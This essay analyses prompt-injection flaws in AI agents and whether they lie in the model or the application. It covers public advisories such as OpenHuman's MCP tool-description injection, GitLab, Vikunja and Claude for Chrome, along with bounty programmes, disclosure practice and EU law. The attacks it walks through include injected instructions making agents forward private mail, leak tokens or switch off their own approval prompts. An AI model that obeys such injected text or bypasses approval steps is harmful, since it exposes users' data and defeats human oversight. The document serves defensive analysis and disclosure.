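OpenHuman is an open-source desktop agent that can use tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Before version 0.57.13, it copied the tool names and descriptions sent by each server unchanged into the model's input on every turn, according to *Openhuman*, vuln.today's list of the product's known flaws. A malicious server could therefore give the model instructions before the agent had called any of the server's tools. The user had to connect the server first, but some users find servers in community registries, where the operator may be a stranger.

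The chain failed both where the harness builds the input and where the model obeyed the injected instructions. OpenHuman had a detector for such instructions, but it screened only the user's messages, which were harmless in this attack, and not the tool descriptions.

The repair for this flaw (CVE-2026-54140) cleans and validates the text that servers send. It closes the reported route, but it may not stop every attack through tool descriptions, because a description is supposed to influence how the model acts. "Call this tool before making a payment" could be normal documentation from an honest server or an attack from a dishonest one, and a filter that checks only the wording can't separate the two. Limiting the data that an outside server's tools may receive would protect the user in either case.

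The same release fixed a permissions flaw (CVE-2026-54142). OpenHuman checked the user's connected email and chat accounts in the background, every 20 minutes by default, and its approval step treated anything the agent did outside a chat as already authorised. An email containing injected instructions could therefore make the agent forward private mail or post messages in the user's name without an approval prompt. The only practical obstacles vuln.today mentions are that the user must have connected an account and that the model does not always comply. Retraining could have made the model comply less often, but it would not have added the missing prompt. Direct messages through Yuanbao, a chat service, got past the same approval step (CVE-2026-54141), so a repair that covered only the background checks would have left that route open.

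Sometimes the harness gives outside text the wrong label. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, another public listing, includes a flaw in the task manager Vikunja. One of Vikunja's components put project titles and task descriptions in the part of a coding agent's input meant for authoritative instructions. Anyone who could edit a task could then instruct the agent, and training the model to rank its sources by authority would only make this worse. Vikunja's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.7.1 of their software. No change to the model's weights could have replaced that repair without also weakening the ranking.

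GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, has had two documented flaws of this kind, twenty months apart. The first let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion that only certain people may read. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) records this flaw in versions from 16.0 onward. GitLab fixed it in three releases at once, 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, because it maintains several versions in parallel. The record was published in February 2025, ten months after GitLab reserved its number.

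GitLab restricts access to its report on the flaw, so what it changed isn't public. Since the repair came in new releases of GitLab's software, it was presumably a change to the application, such as narrower access to issues or a different way of building the prompt. If the agent could read only what the person who wrote the text could read, it would have nothing private to leak to that person, whereas a reworded prompt would only make the leak less likely.

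GitLab announced the second flaw (CVE-2026-96893) in October 2026. One of its employees had found it. A logged-in user could insert text into an agent's instructions and possibly make the agent run commands that GitLab would attribute to someone else. GitLab traced the cause to the code that builds the conversation for the model. The flaw affected only version 19.1 and later, so development after the first repair had introduced a new route for the same class of attack.

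### When the model had nothing to refuse

In some cases a better model would not have helped, because the attacker did not need the model to obey a suspicious instruction. In Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, a click on Anthropic's website can start one of nine predefined tasks, including one that works with the user's Gmail. In May 2026 Manifold Security reported that the extension never checked whether the click came from a person. As TechRadar explains, any other extension in the same browser could forge a click.

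In the default mode, the forged click could not reach the user's mail unless the user approved the task in a dialog box. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran silently. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. The model and the missing check were the same in both modes, so the permission the user had granted raised the flaw from serious to critical.

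The model made no mistake here. Anthropic had written the task, and it reached the model the same way a genuine request would. The extension was the confused deputy, because it used the user's authority on behalf of another program. Anthropic's browser tests would not have revealed the flaw, because they put the attack in the content the agent reads.

Manifold proposed a one-line code change that rejects forged clicks. Anthropic acknowledged the report a day after receiving it, but the faulty code was unchanged eight updates later, in version 1.0.80 of 7 July. Manifold also found that the extension's side panel would skip every permission check if its web address contained a certain setting. Attackers could not reach this setting remotely at the time, though another flaw might have exposed it. Like the Strands tools, the side panel has an approval step that something other than the user can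 turn off.

Other flaws in the extension also concerned who could give the model a task. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that researchers at the security company Koi showed that a malicious website could silently send prompts to the assistant. The model followed the attacker's words, but they arrived as a prompt rather than as text on a page it was reading. Anthropic patched the flaw.

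In another case, a malicious extension could send commands to Claude through Claude's Chrome extension. Anthropic added checks, but the researcher who had found the flaw considered the repair partial. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*, the code that accepted outside messages remained, and the new checks mainly covered the standard mode. The researcher said that an attacker could switch Claude's extension to a more privileged mode and run the same kind of command without a clear approval prompt. A repair to an application can therefore be incomplete, as training can, but in this case someone who read the code could identify what the repair had missed.

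### Patching code and retraining the model

OpenAI came closer to a repair by retraining when it responded to an attack that made its Atlas browser agent send a resignation letter. OpenAI's automated attacker had found a new class of injections, and the company then released a newly trained model for the agent with stronger safeguards around it. Users can't tell how much each change contributed, because OpenAI released both at once. Because the attack came from its own testing, OpenAI could also choose when to release the update and what to include.

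The two kinds of repair need different tests. To check the `python_repl` patch, a developer can send a call through `batch` with the approval setting turned off and see whether the prompt still appears. Ordinary code gives the same result each time, so one test is enough for that route. The developer can report the result as a version number, as AWS did, and customers can check whether their installation is older or newer than 0.8.5.

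Retraining changes a probability, and estimating it takes many attempts. Suppose that testers want to show that a retrained model obeys a certain kind of injection with probability less than *p*. If the true rate were *p*, they would see no successes in *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring this below 5%, they need

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

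To show that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time, testers therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even then, the result applies only to the model tested and to attacks like those in the test. MITRE's catalogue entry on prompt injection, which CIRCL reproduces, advises developers to run the same test several times because a model's output varies, and to test again whenever they use a new model or the weights change.

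Retraining a model reduces risk in far more products than a patch does. The Strands patches closed six holes in one package and did nothing for MoviePilot, where the model could confirm its own dangerous commands. A model less willing to obey a stranger's text would have made most of these attacks less likely to succeed in both products, and in others whose flaws nobody had yet found. That is a large benefit when vendors discover attack routes one at a time, but the reduction may be too small to rely on. Even the 0.56% attack success rate that Anthropic measured for Opus 5 in coding means about one success in 180 attempts. If an agent can turn off its own approval prompt, one success is enough to run an attacker's program.

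Later changes can undo both kinds of repair. GitLab's second flaw appeared when its developers changed the software, and Opus 5.5 got worse at resisting some malicious instructions. Code is easier to protect, because a developer can keep the test for a repaired flaw and run it automatically before every release. A model's maker can also rerun its old attacks, but a good result would show only that those attacks still rarely succeed, and the new model may have learned to recognise them. Retraining can also affect ordinary work. OpenAI's retrained GPT-5-Mini, for example, did slightly worse in chat. A patch's side effects are usually confined to the feature it changes.

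The repairs also reach users in different ways. A company that runs a product on its own servers can protect every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Users of Strands had to install the new version themselves, and AWS warned that anyone with a modified copy of the code had to add the fix to it. Retraining a model likewise does not protect products that still use the older version, and if the maker has published that version's weights, copies of them will remain in use.

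Code patches work best when the attack used an ability that the agent never needed. Strands agents didn't need to switch off the approval prompt, and Agentforce didn't need to contact a domain that Salesforce no longer owned, so the vendors could remove those abilities without affecting legitimate tasks. No such patch exists for an agent that has to pay whatever bill it finds in a file, because the attacker abuses the same ability that the user asked for.

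## Tests for deciding where a particular flaw lies

A vendor's fix doesn't settle where the flaw was, and security researchers who agree on every step of an attack can still disagree about what to call it. Joseph Thacker argues in his post *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025) that prompt injection is usually not a vulnerability. His friend Daniel Miessler replied the same month in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, arguing that it is.

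### What the argument is about

Thacker claims that in around 95% of cases the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an injection has redirected it, and that the injection is only the means of delivering the attack. In the post's example, an attacker emails someone whose assistant can read the inbox, and the message tells the assistant to pass on a summary of the user's mail, including a login code. The application may leak the summary by loading an image whose web address contains it, much as in ForcedLeak, or by letting the assistant send email or fetch web pages. Developers can close these routes without changing the model if the application blocks images from unapproved sites, asks the user before sending any email, and fetches only addresses that the user supplied.

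The 95% figure is an impression, not a count. Thacker's main exception is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can get text into the logs can tell the AI to ignore a real break-in. The harm is a missing alert, so the developer has no dangerous action to forbid, and a person who checked everything would be doing the AI's job. Thacker also makes an exception for applications where an AI makes critical decisions without oversight. This exception is harder to accept, because leaving out oversight is a design decision. By Thacker's own reasoning, the flaw would be in the application, unless oversight would defeat the product's purpose.

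Miessler replies that an exposure is still a vulnerability even when people have to accept it. His example is the Pope, who has to walk among thousands of people, any of whom might attack him. The Pope's staff should count that closeness as a vulnerability even if his mission requires it, because they may then think of alternatives, such as a body double. Similarly, Miessler fears that people who treat a model's confusion of instructions and data as unavoidable will stop looking for architectures without it.

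The principle is sound, and the CVE Program applies it by recommending that a vulnerability be assigned an identifier whether or not a fix is available. But the program also advises against counting behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. An assistant that obeys a stranger but can't harm anyone would not qualify, which is close to Thacker's point. Miessler compares the model to the Pope's body, a component with a built-in limitation, but a frail body is in danger only because somebody planned a walk through a crowd, so the example doesn't show whose flaw it is.

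Miessler also argues from consistency. Everybody calls SQL injection a vulnerability, and it too arises because a system can't tell commands from data. This precedent supports the word "vulnerability" but not the idea that the flaw is in the model. In a typical SQL injection, the flaw is in the application that pasted untrusted text into a query, so developers fix the application and leave the database alone. This works because parameterised queries exist, whereas a prompt has no formal syntax to correct, as Willison pointed out in 2022. Miessler accepts this difference.

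On a third view, prompt injection is a weakness for designers to work around, not a vulnerability to track. Microsoft (2025) draws a similar line, describing indirect prompt injection as a technique that can lead to various security impacts, such as stolen data. Supporters of this view have a good answer to Miessler's demand for consistency, because CWE-89, the label Miessler cites for SQL injection, is itself an entry in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, and prompt injection has an entry too. But a type of flaw and its instances can both have records. GCVE's *CWE-1427 Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 product vulnerabilities under that type. Working around a catalogued weakness is also unusual. MITRE's *About CWE* presents the catalogue as a way for designers to eliminate weaknesses before deployment, which nobody can yet do with prompt injection.

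Calling a flaw a weakness doesn't show whether it lies in the model or the application. MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes prompt injection as a fault in how a product builds its prompts, which would put it in the application. But the entry also says that training can introduce the weakness if it doesn't account for malicious input, and a note warns that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause. NIST's glossary page *weakness* collects several definitions, including a "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior" and poor coding practices. A model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources fits the first of these but hardly fits the second, because nobody coded it.

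Much of the argument is therefore about the word "vulnerability", and Thacker and Miessler could agree on every fact about an attack and still label it differently. Thacker wants bug reports to name what must be fixed, and complains that companies have dismissed different bugs as duplicates because each report mentioned prompt injection. Miessler wants an organisation to count everything that adds to its risk, but concedes in a note that bug bounty programmes have a different goal and may need to see a specific attack and its impact.

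Some of the disagreement is real, though. Thacker's 95% figure implies that developers can nearly always prevent the harm without sacrificing the product's purpose, and Miessler's hope for new architectures implies that a different model could have prevented it. Investigators can check whether each claim holds for a particular flaw.

### Four tests

The substitution test keeps the application and replaces the model. If the attack then fails, the original model's behaviour was necessary for the harm. The attacker must be able to adapt the attack to the new model, because text tuned to one model may fail on another that is no more resistant in general. The new model must also still be able to do the application's normal tasks, which attack success rates alone don't show.

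*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that distinguishes resisting an instruction from discarding the text that contains it. In one example, the model has to list every university mentioned in a passage, and the researchers insert the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the question answers "California". One that treats it as text adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. Llama 3.3 70B obeyed 52.2% of the inserted questions and ignored 3.5%. The version with SecAlign training obeyed 0.7% but ignored 29.0%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar loss when they asked both kinds of model to summarise emails and flag any attacks. Neither model sent anything it shouldn't have, but the ordinary one flagged 89.8% of the injections and the SecAlign one 54.6%. A replacement model that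 stops an attack by dropping part of the user's mail therefore still has a fault, though a different one.

The permission test keeps the model and removes as many of the agent's permissions as it can while still letting the user's task succeed. Without that condition, the test would always place the flaw in the application, because an agent with no permissions can do no harm. The CVE Program has a comparable rule for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. Each product that uses the functionality insecurely gets its own identifier if a secure way to use it exists, and they all share one if not. For a language model, whether a secure way exists depends on the task.

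A third test is whether a party broke a promise, since the CVE definition of a vulnerability covers violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy". *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyses agents in terms of promises and places ultimate responsibility on the wrapper around the model, because the wrapper offers the user a service. If a tool returns false results, the wrapper ought to reject them. However, a company can do well on this test by promising very little, and the same paper notes that terms of use can pass responsibility for safe use to the user. A model maker's published ranking of sources is also weaker than a guarantee, because it states how the model should behave without promising that it always will.

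Implicit promises partly close that gap. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives a plausible version of what users expect, which is that outside content may inform the task but cannot by itself authorise a departure from it. This does not settle whether the model's maker or the developer owes the user that protection.

The cost test comes from the economics of accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the principle, from Shavell's 1987 analysis, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar principle, based on which party is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk.

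The answer depends on how many products share the problem. Suppose that narrowing permissions costs a developer $2,000 per product, and that retraining costs the model's maker $5 million. For a single product, narrowing permissions is far cheaper. Once more than 2,500 products need the repair, retraining costs less in total, although it only makes the attack rarer. Lost work matters too. Hermon and colleagues show that the best balance between obeying too much and ignoring too much depends on how much harm each error does in a given deployment. Dropping a sentence is a serious fault in a translation service but may be acceptable in an agent with access to a bank account. Usually the developer knows which kind of product it is and the model's maker doesn't.

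### The tests applied to four email assistants

The **original assistant** is the one that sends bank statements to a stranger while summarising the unread mail.

The **contract reader** is an assistant that can only read mail and show the user a plain-text summary. A new supplier sends a contract with a two-year minimum term and hidden instructions to describe it as cancellable at any time. The user believes the summary and signs. The model's maker had guaranteed that the model would not follow instructions in text returned by tools. The developer had warned users that summaries might contain errors.

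The developer of the **mislabelling assistant** advertised that only the account's owner could give it orders, but the harness tags incoming mail as the user's messages. When a stranger emails "send me the latest bank statement", the assistant sends it.

The **client assistant** works for a consultant, who asks it to finish a report and then follow the instructions in the client's email. The email contains the line "Send the completed report to the address below". An attacker who had broken into the client's account wrote the email and chose the address. The developer had advertised the assistant as safe to leave unattended with client mail.

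| Assistant | Would a more resistant model stop the attack? | Would narrower permissions stop it and leave the task possible? | Whose promise was broken? | Who could prevent it most cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Usually | Yes | Unclear | The developer |
| Contract reader | Usually | No | The model maker's | The model's maker |
| Mislabelling | No | Yes | The developer's | The developer |
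| Client | No | No | The developer's | The developer or the user |

For the contract reader, all four tests place the flaw in the model. The assistant has only the permission it needs to read the mail. *The Devil is in the Context* calls an attack like this content-only manipulation, because it changes what the agent reports but not its sequence of actions. A check on which tools the agent calls, or in what order, would find nothing wrong. The developer could ask users to read every contract themselves, but users bought the assistant to avoid that. This case is the email version of Thacker's log analyst, and it shows that a product with almost no permissions can have this flaw.

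For the mislabelling assistant, the tests all point to the application. A better model would still obey text tagged as the user's, but the developer can correct the tag, as Vikunja's developers did with a similar flaw. Narrower permissions would also have protected the bank statements, though the mislabelling would remain.

The tests give different results for the client assistant because the user wants it to act on text that somebody else wrote. *The Devil is in the Context* illustrates this with the same line about the completed report, which is content to report if the user asks for a summary but a legitimate command if the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Here the model did what the user asked. Another model could refuse, but it would have to refuse honest clients as well, since nothing in its input distinguishes the attacker's address from a real one. Removing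 permission to send would stop both the attack and the job. So the substitution test doesn't place the flaw in the model, and the permission test, with its condition, doesn't place it in the application. The promise test does place it with the developer, who advertised more than the product could deliver, but a more modest advertisement would have changed that result without making anyone safer.

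The result of the cost test depends on what the application can look up. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a way to let an agent act on a value from an untrusted source. A component that never sees the value works out from trusted sources what the value should be, and ordinary code then checks whether the two match. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get a different value through it. On one benchmark, an agent with this check completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for the computer-use version of CaMeL, and no attack succeeded. If the consultant's address book holds the client's real address, the developer can easily add such a check. With a new client, the model and the email are the same but there is nothing to check against. The easiest precaution may then be for the consultant to telephone, which would shift responsibility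 for preventing the harm from the developer to the consultant.

### Two necessary causes

The original assistant shows why the first two tests can't settle the general dispute, even though it looks like the easiest of the four. Repairing either layer would usually have stopped the attack, so each test correctly identifies one layer as necessary for the harm, and the two findings don't conflict.

Counting the harmful events that each repair would prevent doesn't show whether the model or the application is more responsible. In the earlier invented example of 50 harmful events a year, either repair alone prevents 45, and both together prevent 49.5. Attributing to each layer everything its repair would prevent gives a total of 90 events, although only 50 occur. If one repair follows the other, the first prevents 45 events and the second another 4.5, regardless of which layer is repaired first.

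Averaging over the two orders assigns 24.75 events to each layer, but this split depends on the replacement chosen for the comparison. If the best available model followed 0.5% of injections instead of 0.1%, the same calculation would assign 13.75 events to the model and 33.75 to the permissions, even though the assistant and the attacks would be unchanged.

When an event has several necessary causes, people usually single out the unusual one. A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, and an investigator names the spark because the oxygen is always there. Thacker treats the model's gullibility much like the oxygen, so the careless permission stands out as the cause. Miessler refuses to treat gullibility as background. They disagree partly about what to regard as normal, and that can change. The CVE Program's rules allow for such changes, giving the example of encryption methods that became insecure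 as computers got faster. If most models came to resist nearly all injections, a model that readily obeyed them would look defective, as a careless permission does now.

Under the same rules, CNAs should treat two programming errors as one vulnerability, without ranking them, if one does damage only when the other occurs. That works for listing vulnerabilities but not for deciding what to do about them, because the useful label depends on the decision. A developer who has to protect one product this week should look first at permissions, which the developer can change. Someone choosing between two models for the same product learns more from the substitution test. A customer who wants a refund needs to know what the seller promised.

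The cost test seems the natural way to decide who pays compensation, but holding only the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply responsible has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it. Model makers would have less reason to train their models to resist attacks if developers always paid, and developers would have less reason to narrow permissions if model makers did. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, describes the same difficulty for a computer-use agent that ignores its instructions and causes losses to outsiders. Under negligence law, the victim may struggle to show who was at fault. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, could spare the victim that struggle but might make other parties less careful.

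## Who receives the report and who has to act

Someone who finds a way to hijack an agent has to decide whom to tell. Which company that is depends on whether the attack is considered a model vulnerability or an application vulnerability, but in practice as many as five parties may be able to prevent the same attack.

### What each party can change

| Party | What it controls | What it should do if the model is at fault | What it should do if the application is at fault |
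|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights and training | Retrain, and publish how often attacks still work | Tell customers how the model fails |
| Application developer | Harness, permissions, safeguards | Label text correctly and choose a resistant model | Narrow permissions and add checks |
| Author of a tool server | Tool descriptions and the operations on offer | Very little | Offer narrower operations, such as read-only access |
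| Deploying organisation | Which agents staff use, and which accounts and networks they reach | Switch to a product with a better model | Isolate the agent and limit its accounts |
| User | The task, personal settings and approvals | Very little | Grant less and read approval prompts |

Suppose the original email assistant reaches the user's files through another company's tool server, and the user's employer installed the assistant. The model's maker could have trained it to resist the stranger's message. The assistant's developer could have required approval for outgoing attachments, the server's author could have offered a version that cannot open financial records, and the employer could have left that folder unconnected. Any one of these measures would probably have protected the bank statements, so each party can truthfully say that someone else could have acted.

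The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026. The brief divides security work according to what each party controls. Model developers should anticipate how customers will use their models, help them build safeguards and keep working on resistance to prompt injection. Deployers, the companies that serve agents to users, should isolate the agents, restrict their access, monitor them and, where appropriate, keep logs for investigators. Users decide how much to permit, and according to the brief, the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant. Outside services that agents visit, such as shops, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

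Matching duties to control is sensible, but several parties can have control at once, and the brief has no rule for which of them must act first. In this list, it also defines providers of tools and harnesses but gives them no task, although it later describes the harness as a natural place to check and log an agent's actions.

Companies can respond differently to the same flaw. In a case from 2025 and 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan used one technique against agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. The agents read proposed code changes and bug discussions on GitHub. Guan hid instructions in that text, and each agent leaked keys or access tokens. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid $100 and revised the security section of its documentation.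 GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed sum.

None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, so people running older versions had no notice to act on. Each company dealt with its own product, and nobody was responsible for addressing the attack technique common to all three. Because the reports were private, the developer of another agent with the same flaw would not have learned about it from them.

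### What the bounty programmes pay for

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report flaws, and its rules show which flaws a company accepts responsibility for fixing. The comparison below uses the rules OpenAI (2026) published in March, Anthropic's rules of 7 May 2026 and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*. For Google, the reward amounts come from the trade publication SecurityWeek and the examples come from OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

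| Company | What an injection has to achieve | What the company excludes | Top listed reward for such attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A harmful action or a leak of the victim's sensitive data, at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks | $7,500 |
| Anthropic | Not specified, but the flaw must be in infrastructure or code | Jailbreaks and other problems with the model's responses | Not specified |
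| Google | For example, unlocking a victim's door or sending the attacker a summary of the victim's email | Not specified | $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data, $15,000 for stealing data |
| Microsoft | A security impact on someone other than the attacker | Flaws in OpenAI's models, leaks of the system prompt | $8,000 as manipulation of the model |

The OpenAI figure comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. At OpenAI and Microsoft, a successful injection counts only if it leads to an unauthorised action, a loss of data or some other security impact, and Google's examples fit the same pattern. Anthropic's rules don't mention prompt injection, but TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic began treating such flaws as reportable after the researcher Johann Rehberger showed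 that an injection could make Claude upload a user's private data to an attacker's account.

Microsoft describes prompt injection as the model's mistake but rates its severity by what the application lets the attacker do. In its example, a model wrongly ranks untrusted text above the system prompt. Microsoft rates the flaw critical if the attacker can steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to important.

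The label can also change how much the finder is paid. Microsoft's Copilot programme pays at most $8,000 for manipulating the model, but up to $12,000 for information disclosure and $20,000 for improper access control. A report that qualifies under several headings earns the highest single award. A finder who can trace an attack that manipulates the model to a missing access check therefore has a good reason to report it as an application vulnerability.

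It is less clear who should receive reports of model flaws. Microsoft sends people who find a flaw in an OpenAI model to OpenAI, whose programme covers OpenAI's own products. OpenAI may accept other reports case by case if they offer "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but retraining a model is hardly a discrete step. Anthropic excludes the model's responses from its bounty and gives a separate email address for jailbreaks and similar concerns. A report about the contract reader, which misled its user without taking any unauthorised action, would fit poorly under most of these rules, even though the flaw is clearly in the model according to the tests in the previous section.

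OpenAI's 50% threshold excludes even more findings. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) argues that such a rule, applied to a system whose output varies, would shut out most real findings, such as an injection that works 8% of the time. An attacker who sent that injection to 1,000 similar assistants could expect about 80 victims. The threshold also becomes harder to meet as models improve, because a more resistant model follows each injection less often.

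A company needs some way to reject reports it can't confirm, but an 8% success rate is not hard to check. If the injection still worked that often after a repair, 36 independent attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time, so a few dozen runs would be a reasonable test of the repair. The greater burden is probably the number of reports that a lower threshold would admit.

Rules about duplicates raise a similar problem. Anthropic pays one bounty for all vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If the cause is that the model follows instructions from untrusted sources, hundreds of different attacks could count as one bug, which is the outcome Thacker complained of. If each missing check is a separate cause, each earns its own bounty. Anthropic was also working on a general fix for bypasses of the approval prompt in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and warned that it would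 probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature and needs protection against misuse. An injection could plausibly be either. For AI products, a single Google panel considers both reward tables and pays the higher amount, so a finder can be paid without proving which category applies.

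### The case against reporting every injection

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025), security researcher Michael Bargury argued that privately reporting each successful prompt injection is the wrong procedure. Bargury points out that blocking one prompt barely protects users, because researchers often find another the same day. When a vendor then calls the flaw fixed, its customers believe they are safer than they are. The underlying risk comes from a design choice, since an attacker who takes over an agent can do whatever the agent can do for its user.

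Bargury would treat injections like malware. When security companies find a new virus, they publish its fingerprint as soon as possible so that everybody can defend against it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple as a vulnerability in the operating system. Bargury would reserve private disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture, which a vendor may have introduced by mistake and can repair.

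The repairs described earlier support the second half of this claim. Salesforce's block on untrusted addresses changed the architecture, while a filter for the wording in Noma's report would have been easy to get around. Guan's case also supports Bargury's complaint about secrecy, because private reports led to payments but no public warning.

The comparison with malware is weaker. A virus is usually already in circulation when defenders share its fingerprint, whereas attackers may not know about an injection that a researcher has just invented. Publishing it immediately helps attackers target every product that has the flaw, and a customer may have no defence except to stop using the agent. Individual injections are also more useful to a model's developer than Bargury allows. PIPETTE's results show that training on a varied collection of attacks can make a model resist attacks it has not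 seen, though the developer could learn from published examples as well as private ones.

### When the vendor calls it intended behaviour

Reporting a flaw in the architecture does not guarantee a fix either, because the vendor may reply that the architecture is correct. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, is the clearest example.

A programmer who downloads a software project and opens it in Claude Code sees a dialog asking "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The default answer is yes. The project can include two settings files, one that defines an MCP server and one that approves it. When the programmer presses Enter, Claude Code starts that server as an ordinary program with all of the user's privileges, so it can read passwords and other projects' code. The server runs before the model has done anything, so training the model could not prevent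 this, and if it is a vulnerability, it is in the application.

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to preventing. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic reasoned that the dialog is the security boundary for everything in a project's settings, and that a user who accepts it consents to all of them. Anthropic did fix an earlier flaw that broke this boundary by letting a server start before the dialog appeared. By that reasoning, the boundary is working as designed when a server starts after the user accepts.

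Adversa AI does not dispute where Anthropic drew the boundary, but argues that the user has not given informed consent. Before version 2.1, the dialog warned that the project's settings could run code and offered to open the project with its MCP servers disabled. The new dialog mentions only reading, editing and executing files "here", though the server can reach files anywhere on the computer. Claude Code also shows a red warning, with refusal as the default, when a project tries to switch off the agent's permission checks. It shows no such warning for the setting that starts servers silently, which Adversa AI considers more dangerous. Anthropic answered that the two settings operate on different surfaces and that the warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them, so its absence from the other does not mean a boundary is missing.

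Anthropic's reasoning is consistent, but it depends on what the user understood, and the dialog doesn't mention the most dangerous consequence of accepting it. SecurityWeek adds that whether uninformed consent is legal consent is debatable. The reasoning is even weaker for automated build servers, which test code changes without a user present. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* explains that no dialog appears on these servers, so an outside contributor's proposed change can carry the malicious settings. Anthropic could argue that whoever set up the server consented in advance, but that person never saw the project.

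Adversa AI found the same basic behaviour in coding agents from Google, Cursor and GitHub, though Google's Gemini CLI at least lists the servers by name before the user accepts. Adversa AI chose to publish partly because a finder can report a vulnerability to a vendor but has nobody to report to about a convention that four vendors share.

Anthropic has given similar answers elsewhere. According to VentureBeat, it classified a theft of MCP access tokens, found by the security company Mitiga, as out of scope, and described as "expected" a flaw that OX Security estimated to affect 200,000 MCP servers. When a user turns on the mode that accepts all file edits automatically, Claude Code may change a file that other software later runs. Anthropic's bounty rules hold that user responsible for this known risk.

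Some researchers who report these attacks also think the fix lies outside the model. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes a later attack by Rehberger, in which asking the agent to summarise a web page was enough to let an attacker take it over. Rehberger advised running coding agents in a sandbox, controlling their network access and not trusting the model's output. Organisations that deploy agents can follow that advice without waiting for Anthropic, which had not replied publicly.

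### The manufacturer under EU law

A vendor can use its own definition of a vulnerability to decline a bounty report, but that definition doesn't exempt it from legal duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include software that users install on their own devices. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other provisions apply from 11 December 2027.

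The act puts its main duties on the manufacturer. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's final guidance of July 2026, a company that assembles components into a new product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it bought the components from others. So if the email assistant is an app that users install, its developer is the manufacturer, although another company trained the model.

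Many such apps reach their model over the internet. The European Commission counts remote processing as part of the product if the product needs it for one of its functions and if the manufacturer designed and developed the software or had it made to order. Otherwise, the manufacturer should treat the outside service much like a bought-in component. In its draft guidance of March 2026, the Commission expected manufacturers to assess the risks of such a service, exercise due diligence and put protective measures in the product itself. The final version keeps the distinction between the two kinds of remote processing, according to the consultancy Thomas Murray.

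This rule concerns cloud software in general, but it fairly clearly implies that a developer who rents a model for an agent has to protect the product against that model's failures. A company that makes both the model and the product, as Anthropic does with its Chrome extension, would probably be responsible for both, since browser extensions are in scope. An assistant used only through a web page is generally outside the act, so the same model and tools can carry different duties depending on how the customer gets them.

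The full requirements resemble what people who blame the application already ask for. A manufacturer must judge risks against the security the product needs, and can't use its own costs or tolerance for risk as an excuse. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that if the available measures can't adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Under the Commission's draft, a major change to a rented service that the manufacturer does not control would not make the app a new product in law, but the manufacturer might have to revise its risk assessment. It should also encourage the provider to announce such changes, because new weights can suddenly make an assistant exploitable.

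The reporting duties already in force are narrower. A manufacturer must notify the designated national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the manufacturer has 24 hours to send a first warning about an exploited vulnerability and 72 hours to send more detail, and its final report is due no later than two weeks after a fix. The 24-hour and 72-hour periods begin once an initial assessment has established the facts with reasonable certainty. A researcher's harmless demonstration would not normally trigger them, because nobody has exploited the flaw against a victim.

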